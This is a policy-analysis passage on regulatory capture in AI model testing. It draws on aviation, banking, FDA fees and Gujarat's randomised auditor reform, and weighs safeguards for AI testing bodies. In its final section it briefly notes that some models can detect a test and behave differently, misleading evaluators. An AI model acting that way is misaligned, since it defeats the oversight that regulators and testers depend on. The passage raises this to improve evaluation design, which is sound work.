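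Sceptics suspect that large developers want rules they can meet more easily than their rivals can. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Another interviewee thought some companies support regulation to gain a political advantage when their competitors are doing unpopular things. A company may also prefer one federal law to a collection of stricter state laws, even if it would rather have no regulation at all.

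Some of the companies may be sincere, and one interviewee said that certain companies could be fully committed to putting public health and safety first. A careful company may also need a law to protect it from less careful competitors, which can start selling sooner because they test less. Requiring the same tests of every company would remove that disadvantage and benefit the public as well as the careful company.

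Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave some reasons to doubt that developers wanted regulation to keep out competitors. One said that developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to turn their models into successful businesses. Another said that such barriers don't matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The first argument is much weaker than it was in early 2024, because the leading developers now have large revenues to protect. Training costs still keep most newcomers from building a frontier model from scratch, but a regulatory barrier could matter to a small company that cheaply adapts a downloadable one.

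Recent state laws also don't seem designed to burden small rivals. California's SB 53 and Illinois's audit requirement are aimed at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's lawmakers raised their threshold from $100 million. A company that wanted to hold back newcomers would have preferred the lower threshold. Even a $10 million audit would cost any company required to buy one no more than 2 per cent of its annual revenue. This suggests that weak rules are currently a greater danger than rules that burden small rivals. Weak rules were also the main worry in the 17 interviews, only three of which discussed companies using AI policy against competitors.

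A company's support for regulation is more convincing when the company would have to give something up. Anthropic's proposal would have prevented developers, including Anthropic, from suppressing most criticism in an evaluator's report. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is weaker evidence of good faith, because the law lets a developer choose its auditor and redact the published report. What companies ask for in private would be better evidence than either, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

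Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that have accused others in the industry of regulatory capture, since the accusation is also a convenient argument against regulation. They cite research on Boston's ride-for-hire industry, where the claim that regulators were captured helped to legitimise deregulation.

### Does the evidence meet the standard of proof?

The table compares the three studies, and the change California made to its AI law, with Carpenter and Moss's three requirements.

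| Evidence | A stated public interest | A shift away from it | Industry action that plausibly caused the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' interviews | No single one; interviewees named 14 goals | Not shown; most saw no capture yet | Many reports of action, but no measure of its effect |
| Birhane and colleagues' news articles | Stated broadly, as safety, health and fundamental rights | Not shown | Many reports of action, but no measure of its effect |
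| Tran and colleagues' comments | None | Not shown; many dockets have produced no rule | Comments from businesses, but no measure of their effect |
| Removal of audits from California's SB 53 | Yes, in the state's expert report | Yes, compared with an earlier draft | Probably, since opponents' objections led to amendments |

None of the studies meets the standard, though together they leave little doubt that AI companies work hard to influence policy. The removal of audits from SB 53 comes much closer, because lawmakers dropped them after business and technology groups objected to the bill, even though the state's own experts had recommended outside checks.

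Even this case is open to dispute. Lawmakers may reasonably have decided that there were too few competent auditors, because the field had only a few dozen evaluators. They also knew that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so they might have softened this one whatever the companies said. If it was capture, it was the weak kind, because developers must still disclose much that they could previously keep private. Similarly, the EU made discrimination an optional risk after Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical words, but people disagree about what the AI Act required.

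In both cases, the shift is measured from an earlier draft, because no earlier law existed. Drafts are an imperfect baseline, since drafters may include demands that they expect to give up. SB 53 moved towards the industry's position between its drafts and its final text, but its passage moved policy away from that position, because California had no such law before.

The companies have also lost some disputes. Illinois adopted compulsory audits despite a trade group's opposition, and the EU kept its rule on outside evaluation, with exceptions. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that politicians, as well as companies, can gain control of a testing body. The evidence therefore indicates that companies have probably weakened particular provisions, but not that they control AI regulation as a whole.

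The standard is hardest to apply when capture is alleged to have prevented a rule from being made. Congress has not passed a testing law, and Britain has not introduced the one its government promised. A critic who blames the companies would have to show that these laws would have passed without their opposition. Party conflict, fear of falling behind China and honest doubts about the tests could each explain why the laws don't exist. Many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that capture would lead to an absence of rules, so a strict standard of proof may miss the form of capture that matters most.

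Governments could make capture easier to detect by keeping better records. If a regulator published the level of risk it would accept, and did so before consulting anyone, people could later check whether a new threshold still met that level. The regulator could also publish who asked for each change to a draft and why officials agreed. Companies with sound objections would lose little, because their reasons would be on the record too.

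## What have other industries learned about tests that companies help to run?

Few AI testing rules have been in force long enough for anyone to see how they fail. Regulators of aircraft, banks, medicines and pollution have relied on companies' tests, staff or money for decades, and researchers and official inquiries have studied the results.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this authority. Boeing still paid them, even though their work for the FAA could require them to reject their colleagues' work and delay the company's most important product.

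The FAA delegates because it has too few staff to certify everything itself, and because a manufacturer's engineers usually understand a new system best. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told a Senate committee that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, since the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after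 take-off, killing all 157 on board. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS on both flights.

In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the report. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main factors production pressures and "conflicted representation" by the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. Good Morning America quotes the committee's conclusion that Boeing's failure to classify MCAS as safety-critical helped it avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

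A 2012 simulator test shows how the conflict worked. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee's investigators found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but found no sign that anyone had told the agency.

Other inquiries disagreed about how much was wrong with delegation itself. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS, that the office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certifiers. But in January 2020 a committee appointed by the transport secretary called the certification system effective. Stephen Dickson, the FAA's head, also said the system was not broken, though it could improve.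 Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reported that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so more staff might not have been enough.

Congress tightened the rules for delegation in December 2020, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, but left the certifiers on the manufacturers' payroll. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, supervisors who interfere with those employees face fines, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised certification unit was better protected, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

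### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the traditional approach, rules fix the amount for each broad type of loan. Lending €100 million to companies without a credit rating typically requires €8 million of capital. From 2007, German supervisors let banks with approved risk models base the amount on their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. The aim was to match capital to risk more closely, since banks know their borrowers better than officials do.

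The arrangement gave banks a reason to make low estimates. Suppose 2 per cent of the companies that borrowed the €100 million will default within a year. If the bank's model predicts 2 per cent, the international formula, with its standard assumptions about losses and loan length, requires about €9.2 million of capital. If the model predicts 1 per cent, the requirement falls by about a fifth, to €7.4 million.

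In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual German loans to find out whether banks had done this. They concluded that banks systematically underreported risk, especially the banks that gained most from doing so. In the study's 2016 working-paper version, the models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates.

The financial crisis, which began soon after the new rules, could also have made defaults higher than predicted, but it should have affected loans under both the new and traditional approaches. An earlier version of the study, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the predictions for loans that stayed under the traditional approach. Loans made under the new approach also defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the banks held less capital against them. The banks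 charged these borrowers higher interest, which suggests that they knew about the risk they left out of their reports.

Supervisors had approved the models, but an understated estimate is hard to spot in a small sample. If a model correctly puts each borrower's risk of default at 1 per cent and defaults are independent, there is still about a 26 per cent chance that two or more of 100 borrowers will default, at least double the predicted number. With 10,000 borrowers, chance would almost never produce 200 defaults instead of 100. The researchers could see the pattern because Germany's central bank keeps a register of loans from many banks.

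Behn and colleagues report that large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones. A sophisticated model is expensive to build, so a rule that rewards having one can shift business towards companies that can afford it.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the three economists argue for simpler and more transparent rules. The international committee that writes bank capital rules kept the models but limited how much banks could gain from them. In 2017 it agreed that a bank's total requirement should be at least 72.5 per cent of what it would be under the traditional approach. This floor prevents the worst understatements of risk but does not reveal smaller ones. In the example, the floor is €5.8 million, so the bank that predicted 1 per cent would still save its €1.8 million.

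The EU's code of practice gives AI developers a similar role, since they set their own thresholds and run many of the tests that show whether a model has crossed them.

### Drug companies that pay the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In the 1980s companies and patients complained that it took too long, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for most of its decisions. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $2,374,200 in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors. By 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

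Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that the median review took 26.6 months before the fee law and 9.9 months after a 2012 law expanded the fast routes to approval. Much else changed over those decades, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to the fees.

Researchers disagree about why the fees helped. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifteen studies, describes two explanations. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months and that it made little difference who paid for them, which suggests that taxpayers' money would have worked about as well. Mary Olson found in 2004 that the fees had cut the average review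 time by 34 per cent independently of any increase in resources, perhaps because the FDA now had a financial reason to hurry.

Industry money helped the FDA's drug centre grow from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. These employees worked for the government, and companies did not choose who reviewed their drugs. The evidence does not suggest that individual companies bought favours. Carpenter found no sign that larger or more politically active companies gained more from the fee law, and Olson found that a company's size and experience affected its review times less than before.

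The deadlines caused more concern. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, a pending application was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the surge in approvals moved too, which is good evidence that the deadlines caused it.

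Carpenter and his colleagues then asked whether drugs approved in a hurry had more safety problems. Among 337 drugs from 1993 onwards, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. They had 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. Odds slightly exaggerate differences when an event is fairly common. If 5 per cent of other drugs received a black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 15 per cent of the deadline drugs received one.

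FDA economists disputed this work from the start. Carpenter's first study, in 2008, found serious safety problems in 14 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent of others. After the FDA pointed out errors, he revised the figures to 15 and 5 per cent (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). He admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. The revised study compared 88 drugs approved near a deadline with 226 others. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had serious safety problems, so a few classification mistakes matter.

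Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied to the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting the data and adding factors Carpenter's team had left out, they reported that the link between deadlines and safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant". A drug with troubling data may take longer to review and also be more likely to need a warning later, so it could reach the deadline and cause harm even if nobody had rushed. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, and both the agency and Carpenter had reputations to defend. The surge before deadlines is therefore much better established than the harm.

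Such a surge can happen without fees. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug regulators around the world approve more drugs at the end of the month and the year, though no law requires it. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly and looking again at some of the drugs approved in busy periods, according to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. The Harvard Gazette reported in 2008 that Carpenter preferred more flexible deadlines and "stable growth in FDA resources". The FDA began to follow its review goals less strictly that year.

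The industry also has a say in how the fees are used. Congress has to renew the fee law regularly, and before each renewal the FDA prepares a "commitment letter" saying what it will do in return for the money. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that in a recent letter the FDA promised more than 200 new staff and new kinds of meetings where companies could talk to the agency earlier. No company can buy a particular decision this way, but companies as a group can make speed a higher priority. An AI regulator that depended on renewable fees could face similar pressure to promise four-week reviews of new models, even if its testers thought they needed longer.

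### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit in three seasons, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

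The audit system still worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors could charge so little because they weren't taking all the measurements. A lenient auditor could also expect more business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants in two regions and randomly put about half into a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

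- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

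Plants in the other group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported many false readings. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants in the unreformed group met it. The repeat visits showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent were actually in that range. A reading just under the limit attracts less suspicion than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance.

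The reform cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same season reported more honestly at the plants they had been assigned to, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters. But auditors still reported 39 per cent of the plants under the reform as just below the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat visits, so some were probably still understating pollution.

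Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. An accurate report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten. Accurate reports might have had much less effect in a state where the regulator couldn't act on them.

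Duflo and her colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for example, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for these audits across the state.

### Seven safeguards

The cases support seven safeguards for AI testing, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. A randomised experiment supports three of them, at least in combination: payment that doesn't depend on the client, random assignment and re-testing. Aviation and medicine show the value of technical staff who work for the public. FAA engineers couldn't question a system they barely knew about, and extra reviewers allowed the FDA to make decisions faster.

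The banking case is the best argument for separating the body that sets a standard from whoever checks it, because German banks supplied the risk estimates that determined their own obligations. It also supports a right to publish and access to records that companies don't control. Economists needed the central bank's register to compare predicted and actual defaults. Publication can also expose mistakes, as it did in Carpenter's dispute with the FDA, when he released his data and both sides found errors.

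The argument for limiting job moves between regulators and companies is weaker. Forrest and colleagues list such moves among the possible ways companies influence the FDA, but this influence is hard to measure, and none of the four cases shows whether a ban works. Boeing's certifiers come closest, since they worked for both the company and its regulator at once.

The table shows how far the main public bodies for AI testing had these safeguards in early December 2026.

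| Safeguard | Best evidence | UK: AISI | US: CAISI and the NSA | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment independent of the client | Pollution | Yes, public money | Yes, public money | Yes for its own tests; developers may pay outside evaluators |
| Random assignment of testers | Pollution | No | No | No, though it can appoint experts itself |
| Re-testing of developers' results | Pollution | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, it can demand access |
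| Public technical staff | Aviation, medicines | Yes, with many specialists | Yes, but CAISI is small | Yes, and it can hire outside experts |
| Separate standard-setter and checker | Banking | No; AISI designs and runs its own tests | No; the NSA helps set the threshold it applies | Partly; outside experts wrote the code, but developers set their thresholds |
| Right to publish | Banking, medicines | Partly; AISI publishes selected results | Little; the administration reportedly stopped CAISI's reports in June | Partly; confidentiality rules protect company information |
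| Limits on moves to and from companies | Weak | General civil service rules | General federal ethics rules | General EU staff rules |

All three governments pay their own testers, so the conflict of interest that ruined Gujarat's audits mostly affects private evaluators of AI. But AISI and CAISI still depend on developers for access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for contracts. The AI Office can demand access by law but has had little time to use that power.

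Random assignment would make the most difference where a law requires private audits. Illinois will let developers choose their auditors, as the EU's code does. If one organization refuses developers' money, as AVERI does, a developer can still go to another. A state could license auditors, collect a fixed fee from every developer and assign the auditors at random. It would have to exclude auditors who work for a competitor, and there are so few evaluators that it might sometimes have only two or three to choose from.

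In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors would partly separate the NSA's two roles. Industry fees could also pay for public staff, as they did at the FDA. Charging five developers $20 million a year each would raise $100 million, the amount the draft Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI. The FDA's experience suggests fixing the fee for many years and making no promises about speed in return.

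### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Gujarat reform had a great advantage because everybody agreed what to measure. Auditors and engineering colleges used the same methods, looked for the same pollutants and compared their readings with the same legal limit. The other industries also had outcomes that companies couldn't easily redefine, such as aircraft crashes, loan defaults and the side effects that eventually appear in patients. Even in the dispute over FDA deadlines, both sides accepted that a drug withdrawn for safety reasons was a bad result. They disagreed about how to count warnings and which drugs to compare.

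AI has no agreed measure of harm to check its tests against. A model's score on a simulated company network is used as a proxy for damage that nobody has reliably measured, and experts disagree about how closely the two are related. Repeating the test would show whether the evaluator reported the score honestly, but not whether the test measures the danger.

An AI regulator could therefore copy the Gujarat reform and get truthful results from a test that measures the wrong thing, which wouldn't show whether its rules had reduced harm. The researchers in Gujarat could tell because they measured the smoke. The reform would still be worth having, because a regulator can't improve a test if it can't trust the results.

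Another difficulty is that the experiment covered 473 plants, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. If a government put three of six developers into a reformed system, and all three then reported more honestly than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Random checks also deter an auditor with many clients more than one with few. If a regulator re-tests each audit with a probability of 20 per cent, an auditor with 15 clients has a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁵), while an evaluator with three models has only a 49 per cent chance. An AI regulator would therefore have to re-test most models, though it might be able to because there are so few developers.

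Re-testing is easier for AI in one way, because a second evaluator can give the same version of a model the same questions, whereas a factory's emissions can change between an audit and a repeat visit. But some models can detect a test without being warned, which a factory can't do. If a model behaves differently as a result, both evaluators will record the same misleading behaviour.

Regulators in the older industries could also correct some of their mistakes. Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the FDA can require a warning on the label of a drug it approved too quickly. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. For downloadable models, a regulator has to decide before release, when it has test scores but no record of harm to check them against.
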